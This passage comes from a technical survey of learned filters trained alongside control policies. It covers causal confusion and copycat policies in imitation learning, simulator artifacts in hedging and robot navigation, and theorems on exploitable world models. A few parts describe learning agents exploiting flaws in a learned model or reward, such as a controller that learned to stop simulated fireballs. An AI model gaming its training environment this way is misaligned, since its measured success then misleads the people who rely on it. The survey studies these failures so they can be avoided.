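| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.038 |
| 0.6 | 0.931 | 0.274 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.504 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.664 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.759 |

An agent that always continues from location 6 to the door loses the value in the last column whenever it has no key. As the policy improves, this loss grows, but the training data contain fewer cases that would reveal the mistake. Even under the random policy in the first row, the agent has the key 83% of the time, so always continuing is attractive from the beginning.

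### Performance on and off the usual path

Suau and colleagues trained agents in three grids and tested them throughout training, both in the original grid and in a changed version that forced them off their usual path. In the T-Maze, a patch of ice in the middle pushed the agent from one path to the other, top to bottom or bottom to top. In Key2Door, the agent started near the door without the key. In Diversion, a barrier forced the agent into a row it normally never visited. The agents could have encountered all of these situations in the original grids.

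Two learning algorithms were compared. PPO trains only on data from the current policy, while DQN trains on a buffer of stored experience that includes data from earlier policies.

With PPO, the average return over 10 runs rose at first in both versions of each grid. Once the agents had settled on particular paths, their return fell in the changed version but stayed high in the original. On the ice, an agent that uses only its location walks to the wrong goal after the slip and receives −1 instead of the +1 it received for finishing its usual path. DQN with a buffer of 100,000 experiences remained optimal in both versions of all three grids.

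The difference between the algorithms could have many causes, but a further test varied only the size of DQN's buffer. When DQN kept just its last 10,000 experiences, its return on the ice also dropped. Keeping 10% of actions random at the end of training prevented the drop, even with the small buffer. For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones prevented the drop in the T-Maze but not in Key2Door. These results support the view that narrow data causes the problem, although random noise doesn't always broaden the data in the right places.

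In the later work, Suau linked PPO's failure to a routine rescaling of its advantage estimates. Agents trained on unscaled advantages did well in the changed grids too. In the T-Maze, agents trained on plain action values settled on one path per signal and largely ignored the signal after the start, while agents trained on advantages kept varying their paths and using the signal.

These experiments used three toy grids designed to produce the effect. The agents had no explicit filter, and those that needed memory had only a stack of past observations. The policy network had to do any state estimation itself, and all of it was trained on reward. The experiments are therefore close to joint training in their loss, but not in the structure of the system.

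### When actions reveal the state

A Bayes filter also receives the actions, so one might expect every filter to absorb the policy's habits. For an exact filter with the full history, the mathematics usually rules this out. The probability of a whole sequence of states, actions and observations is a product that contains, at each step k,

T(s_k, a_k, s_{k+1}) · O(s_{k+1}, a_k, o_{k+1}) · π(a_k | what the policy received)

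If the policy receives only the history available to the filter, the factor π is the same for every possible state sequence and cancels when the filter normalizes its probabilities. The exact posterior then does not depend on the policy, so the prediction and correction steps do not contain π.

The cancellation fails if the filter drops part of the history that the policy used, as when an agent in the T-Maze forgets the signal. It also fails if the policy that collected the training data had information that the filter never gets. In that case, the actions are real evidence about the state, but only when that policy chooses them.

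Jonschkowski and colleagues ran an experiment in which the training policies had information that the state estimators lacked. A simulated robot moved through a maze under one of two policies, both of which took 10% random actions. Policy A, hand-coded for exploration, used a depth camera to steer towards open space. Policy B received the robot's true position and followed the shortest path to a random goal. The estimators received only noisy colour images and odometry, so the robot's movements under either policy could reveal information missing from those inputs.

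They trained their particle filter and an LSTM, a recurrent network with a general-purpose memory, on 1,000 trajectories from one policy and tested them on the other. Both estimated the robot's position and orientation. An estimate counted as an error if it was further from the truth than the robot's average step. The first row of the table comes from a separate comparison in the same maze.

| Training policy | Test policy | Particle filter, error rate | LSTM, error rate |
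|---|---|---|---|
| A (exploration) | A | 1.6% | 6.0% |
| A (exploration) | B | 5% | over 80% |
| B (shortest path) | A | 26% | over 80% |

Jonschkowski and colleagues attribute the LSTM's failure to how it received its inputs. The network took the image features and the action together and learned to use anything in them that improved the estimate. If the robot drives faster in a long hallway than in a small room, for example, its speed reveals where it is. The LSTM had learned to infer the state from the policy's choice of action, and that inference failed when the policy changed.

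The particle filter uses the action only in its motion model and the image only in its measurement model. A high speed therefore moves every particle further, but it cannot give particles in the hallway more weight than those in the small room.

Jonschkowski and colleagues think the likely cause of the particle filter's 26% error when trained on policy B and tested on policy A is coverage, since A visits the places that B visits, but B leaves out many that A visits. End-to-end training might also produce such an error, because it tunes both of the filter's models together on the same trajectories. They argue against this explanation because the change from B to A was equally difficult for filters whose models they had trained individually.

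The comparison is good evidence that training on the accuracy of the whole filter did not add to the error, but it is not evidence about training on a task loss. The protection also depends on the particles representing positions. In a filter like that of Ma and colleagues, where particle coordinates have no assigned meaning, the motion network could store the last action in a coordinate, where a policy could read it.

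Both methods had low errors on either policy when trained on an equal mix of data from A and B. For the LSTM, this is partly because the training data now included the behaviour of both policies. Jonschkowski and colleagues point out that for the LSTM to work with any new policy, its training data would have to cover the whole range of possible policies, which is rarely practical.

### Imitating an expert

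Imitation learning has a supervised form of the same problem. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict an expert's action from recorded observations. Suau stresses that the misleading correlations here come from the expert's regular behaviour, whereas in reinforcement learning they come from the agent's own behaviour.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. When the network drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it doesn't brake. They call this causal misidentification, and later work generally calls it causal confusion.

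One experiment added the expert's previous action to the policy's input in five control tasks and video games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number drawn in a corner of the screen. Policies with this extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as policies without it or never performed as well. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out expert actions better but scored worse when it played.

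How strongly an input correlates with the expert's action does not show whether it causes that action. In the MountainCar task, where an underpowered car must climb a hill, the two causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, while the previous action, which was not a cause, shared 0.654 bits. Conditioning on the whole previous step did not help identify the causes, because it reduced all three figures to below 0.03 bits.

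To fix this, they tested different explanations in the environment. They trained one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden and told it which inputs were hidden, so it could act as a different policy for each subset. They ran some of these policies, used linear regression to estimate how each input affected the total reward, and kept the best subset. After tens of episodes in MountainCar and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one without the misleading input.

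The method needs inputs that separate causes from misleading variables. When de Haan and colleagues rotated the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed several variables, the reward after these trials fell from −137 to −145. A learned filter's output may well mix variables in the same way, which would make the method harder to apply to it.

### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the common case in which the misleading variable is the expert's last action and the network recovers it from past observations. In the paper's example, a car waits at a red light and drives off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action predicts the correct action in every frame except the one where the driver switches from brake to throttle. It would be right on 99.75% of the frames in a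 400-frame recording, but in a real car it would never leave the light.

They expected this to happen when an expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the last action is easy to recover from the history. They tested six simulated robots whose sensors gave joint positions but not velocities, so a policy needed at least two frames to infer velocity. The expert had trained with full information.

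A separate network, trained to detect copying, predicted each action from the nine before it. On Hopper, its squared error was 0.0086 for the expert's actions and 0.0011 for the cloned policy's. The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's in all six tasks, and the tasks with the largest gap tended to have the lowest reward relative to the expert. A walking robot fell because it kept one knee extended when it should have bent the knee.

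The remedy removes the unwanted information from the policy's internal encoding of the history. An encoder produces a vector e from the observations, and the rest of the policy chooses the action from e. A second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action from e, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove information that the policy needs, because consecutive actions are usually similar. Wen and colleagues therefore gave the adversary the current action as well. The encoder then maximises

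H(a_{t−1} | e_t, a_t)

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains when both the encoding and the current action are known. The encoder gains nothing by hiding information that the current action already contains. They also added a penalty on the total amount of information in e.

With the remedy, the mean reward rose from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot. The experts scored 1,780 and 2,428. A recurrent policy without the remedy scored only 315 and 190, so a learned memory did not solve the problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement was not yet significant when the policy took images as input.

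For a jointly trained filter, e corresponds roughly to the filter's output. A filter needs the previous action for its prediction step, and a good velocity estimate contains some information about that action. An adversary that removes the shortcut could therefore also damage the state estimate.

### Why held-out demonstrations hide the fault

In each of these studies, the standard check for overfitting would have missed the problem. That check holds out part of the demonstrations and measures how well the policy predicts each action from the history before it. The expert produced all of those histories, so a policy that copies the previous action does well because it is copying the expert, who was usually right.

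In deployment, the policy's own actions produce the history it receives as input. When a light turns green in a held-out recording, the expert soon presses the throttle, and a policy that copies the previous action is correct again after one wrong frame. In a real car there is no expert to copy, so the policy keeps repeating its own braking and never drives off.

Holding out whole demonstrations instead of single rows does not help, because the same expert produced them. The worse policy can even score better on this check, as two comparisons show. de Haan and colleagues took the driving results from Wang and colleagues (2019), who trained policies in a realistic driving game with and without the car's past positions. Wen and colleagues obtained the Hopper results with the adversary but without the information penalty. Lower is better for both held-out measures.

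| Policy | Held-out prediction | Performance in use |
|---|---|---|
| Driving, with history | Perplexity 0.834 | Distance 144.92, 6.49 collisions |
| Driving, without history | Perplexity 0.989 | Distance 268.95, 3.38 collisions |
| Hopper, plain cloning | Squared error 0.00089 | Reward 293 |
| Hopper, with adversary | Squared error 0.00948 | Reward 683 |

On Hopper, the policy with more than ten times the prediction error earned over twice the reward, so choosing between the two by held-out error would have selected the policy that earned less.

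The LSTM in the maze had the same fault, even though it estimated a state rather than an action. Its error was 6% on new trajectories from the policy that generated its training data but above 80% on trajectories from another policy, so only data from a different policy could expose the dependence.

### Evidence since 2025

Later work treats these problems as unsolved. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) introduced a driving simulator and benchmark in which the planner's own actions affect what it sees next, so copying shows up as bad driving. *GABRIL* (2025) uses human demonstrators' recorded gaze to steer the network's attention towards the causes of their actions.

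Robotics researchers still report that a longer memory can make a policy worse. *BPP* (2026) notes that most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation, partly because adding past observations often hurts performance. It argues that copying is only one cause, because a policy can also learn to rely on the many irrelevant patterns over time in a long sequence, even without a record of past actions. Its method uses a vision-language model to select the meaningful moments in the history. *Workspace Models* (2026) also names causal confusion and copying as obstacles, and adds that training on full histories takes more data than robot projects usually have.

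A related problem arises in reinforcement learning with recurrent networks, which are often trained on short segments of longer trajectories to save computation. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the missing earlier part of a trajectory can influence both the actions in the segment and the later rewards, which creates a spurious correlation between them. This is the case in the derivation above where the policy used history that the learner no longer has. The same problem could occur when a learned filter is trained on short segments.

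Most agents in this literature store the past in a stack of frames or a recurrent network, without an explicit filter. Jonschkowski and colleagues used an explicit filter but did not train a policy on its output. The evidence therefore shows that learned systems exploit regularities in behaviour, but only suggests how often an explicit filter trained jointly with its policy would do so.

*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that comes closer to exploiting an estimated quantity. The policy, trained by imitation, copied the last velocity command it had sent. When it no longer received that command, it copied the measured velocity instead. If a drone follows its commands well, its velocity is close to the last one commanded, so the measurement carries almost the same information. On many drones, this velocity is the output of an onboard filter. Hiding past actions from the policy may therefore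 achieve little when the state estimate still reveals them, and the designer can't remove the velocity as well because the drone needs it to fly.

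## Artifacts inherited from the simulator, the noise model or a learned world model

A policy can inherit an artifact that its own behaviour did nothing to create. Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulator that draws a random floor friction at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The robot's filter estimates the friction from how much the wheels slip. Because every reading in the simulator is evidence about the same number, the exact posterior steadily narrows, and ten minutes into an episode the filter is right to disregard an odd reading. In a real building, the robot may roll from carpet onto wet tiles in the eleventh minute. The filter, though exactly correct for the simulator, then gives a wrong estimate with high confidence.

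A running average has the same weakness. If a sensor reads +1 a hundred times and the quantity it measures then changes to −1, the average of all readings takes another 100 readings to reach zero. An estimator that moves 10% of the way towards each new reading takes only 7.

The running average is still the better estimator if the quantity never changes. The average of 100 noisy readings has one hundredth of the error variance of a single reading, while the 10% estimator never gets below about one nineteenth. A Kalman filter that starts with no information and has no process noise computes this average, because its gain for the nth reading is 1/n. Adding process noise stops the gain from falling to zero, so the filter keeps responding to new readings. The right choice depends on whether the quantity will change in deployment, and a simulator with a fixed parameter trains the filter only for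 the case where it doesn't.

### Uncertainty that shrinks with the clock

Engineers often randomise a simulator's parameters so that the policy learns to handle many values. *Robust Control Under Stationary Ambiguity* (Mueller, Akkari and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resulting robustness declines during each episode if the simulator draws the parameters only once per episode. At the start, the values are unknown and the policy has to act cautiously. As observations arrive, it can infer the values and tailor its actions to them.

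Let X_t be the hidden parameter at time t and Y_t the observation. The filter is

π_t = P(X_t | all observations up to time t)

If X never changes, and different values of X produce different distributions of observations, a theorem by Doob implies that the posterior π_t concentrates on the true value. Even if some values of X produce the same distribution, the average variance of the posterior never increases while X stays fixed. Mueller and colleagues call uncertainty about X "ambiguity" and its steady decline "vanishing ambiguity".

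As an alternative they propose stationary ambiguity, which requires the filter process to be stationary. For every time t, every shift s and every length k, the sequences

(π_t, …, π_{t+k}) and (π_{t+s}, …, π_{t+s+k})

must have the same distribution. The uncertainty can still rise in a turbulent market and fall in a calm one, but it cannot depend on how long the episode has been running.

Their simplest way to meet this requirement is to refresh the parameter occasionally. At each step, the simulator keeps the old value with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws a new one from the same distribution. With α = 0.01 and an episode of 64 steps, about 53% of episodes contain no refresh, and between refreshes the data look exactly as in the original simulator. Old observations gradually lose relevance, so the filter's uncertainty never disappears. The policy also needs a warm-up period of observations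 before it acts, because otherwise it would start each episode with less information than it has later.

Setting α = 0 recovers the simulator with a fixed parameter. Setting α = 1 redraws the parameter at every step, so the history is useless for estimating it.

Stationary uncertainty isn't necessarily realistic. If a simulator with a fixed parameter had an infinitely long past, the policy's estimate of the parameter would already be exact when the episode began. Its uncertainty would be stationary, but only because it was always zero. A simulator can also start with too little uncertainty. In Heston's widely used model of share prices, the hidden volatility (the typical size of price movements) changes over time, but modellers usually start it at the same known value in every episode. A policy trained this way is overconfident at the start of an episode, because that is the only time in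 training when the volatility is known exactly.

Mueller and colleagues first demonstrate the effect in an investment problem simple enough to solve exactly, so poor training cannot explain the result. An asset's average return is high until a certain date and low afterwards. Before the change, the policy that is optimal for a fixed average return earns more than one that is optimal for a drifting average, because it bets more heavily on its estimate. After the change it is slow to reduce its position, and it does worse over the whole period.

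### Three hedging problems

The main experiments concern hedging. A bank that has sold an option owes a payment that depends on future share prices, and it trades the shares to offset that payment. The best trades depend on quantities such as volatility, which the bank can only estimate.

| Problem | Unknown parameter | What the policy observes | Payment owed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock | Volatility | Daily returns | The distance between the final and the starting price |
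| One stock with changing volatility | Correlation between price and volatility | Daily returns and current variance | The same |
| Two stocks | Both volatilities and the correlation between the stocks | Daily returns of both | The gain on the weaker stock, if there is one |

The policy in each problem was an LSTM, and the only training loss was a measure of hedging risk that gives extra weight to large losses, so nothing rewarded an accurate estimate of volatility. To test whether the LSTM had learned one anyway, Mueller and colleagues trained small separate networks, called probes, to predict volatility from its hidden state in the first problem. The probes' error fell as the hedging policy trained, so the hidden state had come to contain an estimate. Mueller and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the policy used all of the information.

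The estimates also depended on whether the simulator kept the parameter fixed or refreshed it during the episode. The probes' error kept falling through the episode with a fixed parameter but levelled off with refreshes. When the volatility jumped from 0.1 to 0.3 on one test path, the probe for the policy trained with refreshes moved quickly to the new level, and its uncertainty band widened. The estimate for the policy trained with a fixed parameter lagged behind, while its band stayed narrow.

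The regime-shift stress test measured how much this hurts performance. The policy received 64 days of prices at one volatility without trading, and the volatility changed on the first trading day. The table gives hedging risk multiplied by 100 for the first problem, and lower is better. The last two rows show the pairs of earlier and later volatility where the two policies differed most in each direction.

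| Test | Policy trained with a fixed parameter | Policy trained with refreshes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator with a fixed parameter | 10.31 | 10.33 |
| Simulator with refreshes | 10.19 | 10.15 |
| Combination most favourable to refreshes | 16.42 | 14.94 |
| Combination most favourable to a fixed parameter | 5.42 | 5.93 |

In the two simulators, the policies differed by less than half a percent. In the stress test, training with refreshes cut the risk by 9% in the best case and raised it by 9% in the worst. This difference barely affects the average over the refresh simulator because large changes are rare there. Both policies lost most when volatility was low before trading and high afterwards, but the policy trained with refreshes lost much less. It did worse mainly on paths where volatility stayed low throughout.

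The other two problems showed the same pattern. With two stocks, the policy trained with refreshes did better except when the volatilities and the correlation barely changed. The refresh probability α mattered little within a wide middle range. A very small α reproduced the weakness of the fixed parameter, while a large one hurt performance even when volatility was constant.

### Results on real share prices

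Mueller and colleagues then tested the idea on the stocks in the S&P 100 index at the end of 2015. They fitted the distribution of volatilities to prices from 2006 to 2015 and tested on prices from 2016 to 2025, in overlapping windows of 128 trading days. For each of ten types of option, they trained one policy with a fixed volatility and one with refreshes, again with α = 0.01. They compared both with the standard Black–Scholes hedging formula, which used either an equally weighted estimate of past volatility or one that favours recent data.

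On four of the ten options, all the methods performed about equally, though the policy trained with a fixed volatility did slightly better. On the other six, the policy trained with refreshes had the lowest risk, often by a wide margin. It was also the best overall in the 10% of windows where volatility changed most. In those windows, the fixed-volatility policy, whose trained filter doesn't discount old data, did worse than the formula with the simple recency-weighted estimate on five of the ten options.

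This test is limited because each policy stayed the same for ten years and could adapt only through the 32 days of prices it received before trading. Retraining a fixed-volatility policy every day would probably help, but Mueller and colleagues point out that each trade would still rest on the assumption that volatility won't change again. Good results on real prices show only that training as if ambiguity were stationary can help, not that real ambiguity is stationary.

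The growing certainty is a filter artifact, because it arises from the simulator drawing its parameters once per episode, and markets have no episodes. Joint training does not cause it, since an exact filter designed for the fixed-parameter simulator and then frozen would become just as certain, and a state loss computed in that simulator would reward that certainty. The experiments are close to joint training in that a task loss shaped an implicit filter, but the policy's trades did not affect prices. A robot's actions do affect what it observes, so policy confounding could add to the problem in robotics.

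### Accuracy against robustness

A filter's noise settings can cause a similar failure even without a hidden parameter or a policy. *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) considers a filter whose measurements come from a learned network that processes camera images. Engineers estimate the measurement noise from the training images, but the real noise may be larger, for example when it rains.

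The filter predicts and corrects like a Kalman filter, with a gain matrix K that stays constant. Al Makdah and colleagues measure its accuracy by the total error variance P(K) that it settles into, where lower is better. They measure its sensitivity by how fast that error grows as the measurement noise covariance R grows:

S(K) = Tr[dP(K)/dR]

They then consider how low a filter's sensitivity can be while its error stays below a limit δ. They prove that this minimum strictly decreases as δ rises from the error of the Kalman filter to that of a filter that ignores its measurements. The Kalman filter is therefore both the most accurate of these filters and the most sensitive. A designer who has already chosen the least sensitive gain for a given error level can reduce the sensitivity further only by accepting a larger error under nominal noise.

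A one-dimensional example makes the trade-off concrete. Let the state shrink by 10% per step and receive process noise with variance 1, and let the sensor measure it directly with noise variance R. With a constant gain K, the error variance settles at

[(1 − K)² + K²R] / [1 − 0.81(1 − K)²]

| Gain | Error variance if R = 1 | Error variance if R = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (optimal for R = 1) | 0.60 | 1.83 |
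| 0.35 (optimal for R = 4) | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| 0 (ignores the sensor) | 5.26 | 5.26 |

A filter that ignores the sensor is perfectly robust to sensor noise but almost useless. Between the extremes, the trade-off between accuracy and robustness varies a great deal. Reducing the gain from 0.60 to 0.55 raises the nominal error by about 1% and lowers the sensitivity by about 12%. The error is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small reduction in gain from there improves robustness with little loss of accuracy. The paper's title therefore overstates the conflict for a designer who expects only modest changes in the noise.

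The theorem assumes linear dynamics that are stable and fully known, independent Gaussian noise and a filter with constant gain. Only the measurement noise changes. The theorem does not cover a wrong motion model, a camera with a systematic offset, or a filter whose gain adapts to the image. A filter that detected rain and raised its R could avoid the trade-off in this example, because it could use a gain of 0.60 in dry weather and 0.35 in the rain.

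Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulated vehicle that follows a set path using only camera measurements of its position. They designed a Kalman filter for a noise variance of 0.1 per axis and a robust filter with a lower sensitivity, then raised the variance to 2.5. The vehicle followed the path better with the Kalman filter when the noise was at or near the expected level, but better with the robust filter when the noise was far from it.

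The tests also used non-Gaussian error distributions from the driving simulator CARLA in clear and rainy weather. Among six filters, the most accurate in clear weather lost the largest share of its accuracy in the rain. The vehicle's motion model is not stable in the sense the theorem requires, so the proof does not cover these tests and they provide only numerical support.

### Specialisation and exploitation

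Because the theorem involves no policy, it shows that a system can fail under distribution shift without exploiting anything. For example, a filter can do worse in the rain because it was tuned for dry weather. This is optimal specialisation, and a drop in performance after a shift does not alone distinguish it from the exploitation of an artifact.

Policies differ in how they use the filter's output. A specialised driving policy treats the estimated position as the car's actual position, so when rain makes the estimate noisy, the car weaves. If an engineer retunes the filter and the estimate improves, the steering improves too.

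A policy that exploits an artifact can drive more dangerously when the state estimate becomes more accurate. Suppose a filter assumes that the car moves in a straight line and corrects itself too slowly. In every bend, the estimated position drifts towards the outside of the road, and the policy learns to brake when it detects the drift. If an engineer then fixes the filter, the drift disappears, the policy no longer brakes, and the car enters the next bend too fast.

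By this standard, the hedging policy trained with a fixed volatility was mostly a specialist. It appears to have used its volatility estimate as a measure of volatility, and its excess confidence came from the simulator. In a real system, joint training can both adapt a filter's gain to the training noise and write a convenient signal into the filter's output.

### Navigation agents that predict and correct

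Robots trained end to end can also learn an implicit filter whose motion model comes from the simulator. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) studied a wheeled robot that had to reach a given point in a building. Its policy was a recurrent network that received camera images, distance readings, odometry, a position estimate from separate localisation software and the previous action. The network output target speeds for driving and turning three times a second.

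The network learned in simulation through reinforcement learning. It was also trained to predict the goal's position relative to the robot as an additional output, with the true position from the simulator as the label. This is joint training with a small state loss, although the filter was implicit in the network's memory.

The simulator's motion model had a large effect on success on the real robot. One agent trained with a model fitted to the real robot, including its delay in reaching a target speed. Another trained in a simulator where the robot reached each speed instantly. On the real robot, the first agent reached the goal in 92.5% of episodes and the second in 10%. Differences between real and simulated images cannot explain most of this gap, because the second agent also did much worse in a simulator with realistic motion, succeeding in 27.6% of episodes compared with 97.6% for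 the first.

Janny and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent combines prediction and correction as a Kalman filter does. They changed the robot's damping, response time and maximum speed in simulation, and separately added noise to its odometry. To compare these changes, which have different units, they replayed 1,000 five-second action sequences and measured how far the robot ended up from where the training dynamics would have taken it.

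For the agent trained with realistic motion, odometry noise reduced success the most for a given distance. Changes in response time and damping also reduced success, but the size of this effect is uncertain because Janny and colleagues call it almost comparable to that of odometry noise in one place and report good robustness in another. An agent that used only its sensors should have been less affected by changed dynamics, and one that used only a motion model should not have been affected by odometry noise. The results are therefore consistent with an agent that combines prediction and correction, but they don't show that the network weighs the two by their uncertainty, as a Kalman filter does.

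Probes gave further evidence of an internal motion model. A linear probe predicted the robot's position from the network's memory over the next 20 steps (about six seconds) with an average error of 0.77 metres. When the probe also received the goal and one previous action, the error fell to 0.44 metres. Some of this accuracy must come from information about the robot's intended route, because a motion model cannot predict future positions without the future actions.

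The agent could adapt to changed dynamics if it knew about them. Janny and colleagues trained a new policy with dynamics that changed randomly in each episode, and gave it the true parameters as an extra input. Across the ranges they tested, success rate rose by up to 31% for changes in response time, 28% for damping and 11% for maximum speed. A real robot would have to estimate those parameters, with some error.

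Some departures from training conditions do no harm. The agent trained with a top speed of 1 metre per second, but on the real robot it succeeded in all test episodes with the limit set to 0.7 metres per second and in 85% at full speed. Janny and colleagues suggest that the benefit of driving more slowly outweighed the difficulty of unfamiliar dynamics.

When the network kept its memory throughout an episode, the real robot succeeded only 40% of the time, and it often failed because it stopped too early. It succeeded in every episode when the system cleared the memory within 2 metres of the goal. Janny and colleagues connect the failures with specifying the goal as fixed coordinates relative to the starting point. The failures may be an artifact of the implicit filter, but the team did not test what in the memory made the robot stop.

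### When the model is both filter and simulator

A learned world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. Many world models compress past observations into a hidden state, which the policy receives as input. Engineers can also train the policy on the model's predictions instead of real experience, so the same network supplies both the state summary and the training environment. If the network has learned a pattern that doesn't hold in the real environment, the policy receives a state summary that reflects this pattern and a predicted reward for acting on it, and nothing in training reveals the error.

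The best-known case is from *World Models* (2018), in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a recurrent network to predict a video game where monsters throw fireballs. They then trained a small controller inside the network's predictions. The controller received the network's hidden state as input and learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated fireballs, which does not work in the real game. This comes close to a policy that exploits a learned filter, but the training was staged, in the terms used here, because training the controller did not update the world model.

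Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, present 26 accounts of learning systems that found unexpected solutions, many by exploiting flaws in a reward or an environment. They conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace, but they selected the accounts for being surprising, so the collection can't show how often such behaviour occurs.

### How exploitable an imperfect model is

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π when the transition model is T, with later rewards discounted. Two models T and T′ are exploitable relative to a task and a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

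J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

If T is the real environment and T′ is the learned model, the learned model ranks the two policies in the wrong order. A model can misrank some pair of policies even if it predicts well on average.

The main theorem states that an imperfect model is exploitable on any large enough set of policies, unless the model ranks all policies exactly as reality does or every policy has the same value. A set is large enough if it contains some policy and every sufficiently similar one. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not remove the problem.

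The proof compares the gradient of the return with respect to the policy's parameters in the model and in reality. Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) in the model and (1, 0.1) in reality. The two gradients point less than 6 degrees apart, but a small step in the direction (0.05, −1) raises the model's return by 0.05 per unit of step and lowers the real return by the same amount. Such a step exists wherever the gradients point in different directions. If they point in the same direction everywhere, the model and reality rank all policies in the same order.

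The example also shows why an exploitable model need not lead to a bad policy: an optimiser that follows the model's own direction, (1, 0), also raises the real return. The theorem guarantees that a misleading comparison exists, but not that training will reach it or that the loss will be large. The theorem also requires a policy that can vary its action probabilities independently in each state, which a small neural network usually cannot do when there are many states.

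To separate small errors from large ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two models ε-exploitable if both inequalities hold by more than ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event one step ahead. The models cannot be ε-exploitable if the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is no longer than

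H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

This safe horizon is 11 steps for δ = 0.01 and ε = 1. A model ten times as accurate extends it only to about 33 steps, because the horizon grows roughly with the square root of the accuracy. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 100 steps, the formula can't rule out a reversal of about 50, half the highest possible return of 100.

The formula describes the worst case, and an ordinary model may do much better. The theorem covers only environments with finitely many states that the agent can observe directly. A POMDP can be rewritten as a fully observed problem whose states are beliefs, but those beliefs form a continuous space, so the theorem still does not apply. The result therefore supports the general concern about learned filters but does not prove anything about a particular one.

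### Short planning in a learned model

Practical results can be better than the theorem might suggest. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) introduces a planner that searches for actions with a high predicted return in a learned world model. An encoder turns the observation into a hidden state. A learned policy proposes five short action sequences, and the planner improves each by one step of gradient ascent on the predicted return. It executes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

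In most cases, this planning raised the score in the actual environment, which suggests that the gradients did not mainly steer the planning toward errors in the model. Across 24 simulated control tasks, the average score was 20.5% higher than with BMPC, the existing method that supplied the world model and the policy. The next table shows actual scores on four tasks with the same trained models.

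| Task | Policy alone | With Dream-MPC | Dream-MPC without the uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot Swingup | 564 | 596 | 583 |
| Humanoid Run | 458 | 531 | 524 |
| Reach | 2,117 | 4,348 | 4,239 |
| Button Press | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The penalty in the last column lowers the predicted return of a sequence when several learned estimates of its value differ. Planning usually helped even without the penalty. Spieler and Behnke attribute the penalty's small effect to the small errors in BMPC's value estimates. In Button Press, planning with the penalty did worse than the policy alone, but there were only three training runs, and the results varied so much that one failed run could explain the difference.

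The penalty mattered more when the planner also collected the training data. However, performance fell in all three groups of tasks when Spieler and Behnke added the penalty to the original sampling-based planner of TD-MPC2, the method on which BMPC builds. Disagreement between value estimates is therefore an imperfect guide to where a model is wrong.

Dream-MPC gives the optimiser little opportunity to exploit the model. It plans only three steps ahead and starts from actions proposed by a trained policy. Each decision takes 15 evaluations of the model, compared with 9,216 for the sampling-based planner. When Spieler and Behnke allowed more gradient steps or a longer horizon, performance fell in some environments. They think an inaccurate model may be the cause.

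The safe-horizon result does not fully cover the planner, even though its horizon is only three steps. The planner uses a learned estimate of the final state's value to account for everything after the third step, and an optimiser can exploit errors in that estimate too. Spieler and Behnke cite evidence that TD-MPC2 overestimates such values. They also tested in the same simulated environments that supplied the training data, so the higher scores show that planning can work in-sample, where the encoder and the world model are most accurate.

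## Choosing between separate, staged and joint training

A flaw in the simulator can affect the policy under any training scheme. If the task loss trains the filter as well as the policy, a filter too simple to estimate everything accurately can become accurate where the task needs it. But the rest of the estimate may become less accurate, which may matter if the task changes.

Researchers in stochastic optimisation have studied this trade-off in a simpler setting, where a fitted model replaces the filter and an exact optimiser replaces the policy. Their theorems show which way of fitting the model gives better decisions, as long as the data distribution stays the same.

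### Fitting a model for accuracy or for decisions

Suppose a bakery decides every evening how many loaves to bake for the next day. The decision w meets a random outcome z, here the demand, and the result is a known cost c(w, z). If P is the true distribution of z, the expected cost is

v₀(w) = E_P[c(w, z)]

The regret of a decision is the amount by which its expected cost exceeds that of the best decision w*:

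R(w) = v₀(w) − v₀(w*)

The bakery doesn't know P. It has n independent observations of past demand and a family of models P_θ. For each θ, an optimiser can compute w_θ, the best decision if P_θ were true. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to get from the data to a decision.

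| Method | How it uses the data | Closest training scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate-then-optimise | Picks the θ that makes the data most probable, then takes w_θ | Separate |
| Integrated estimation-optimisation | Picks the θ whose decision w_θ would have cost least on the data | Joint |
| Sample average approximation | Picks the w that would have cost least on the data, without a model | A policy without a filter |

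The comparison with filters and policies is imperfect because the optimiser always treats the fitted model as true, whereas a learned policy can correct for a filter's errors or exploit them.

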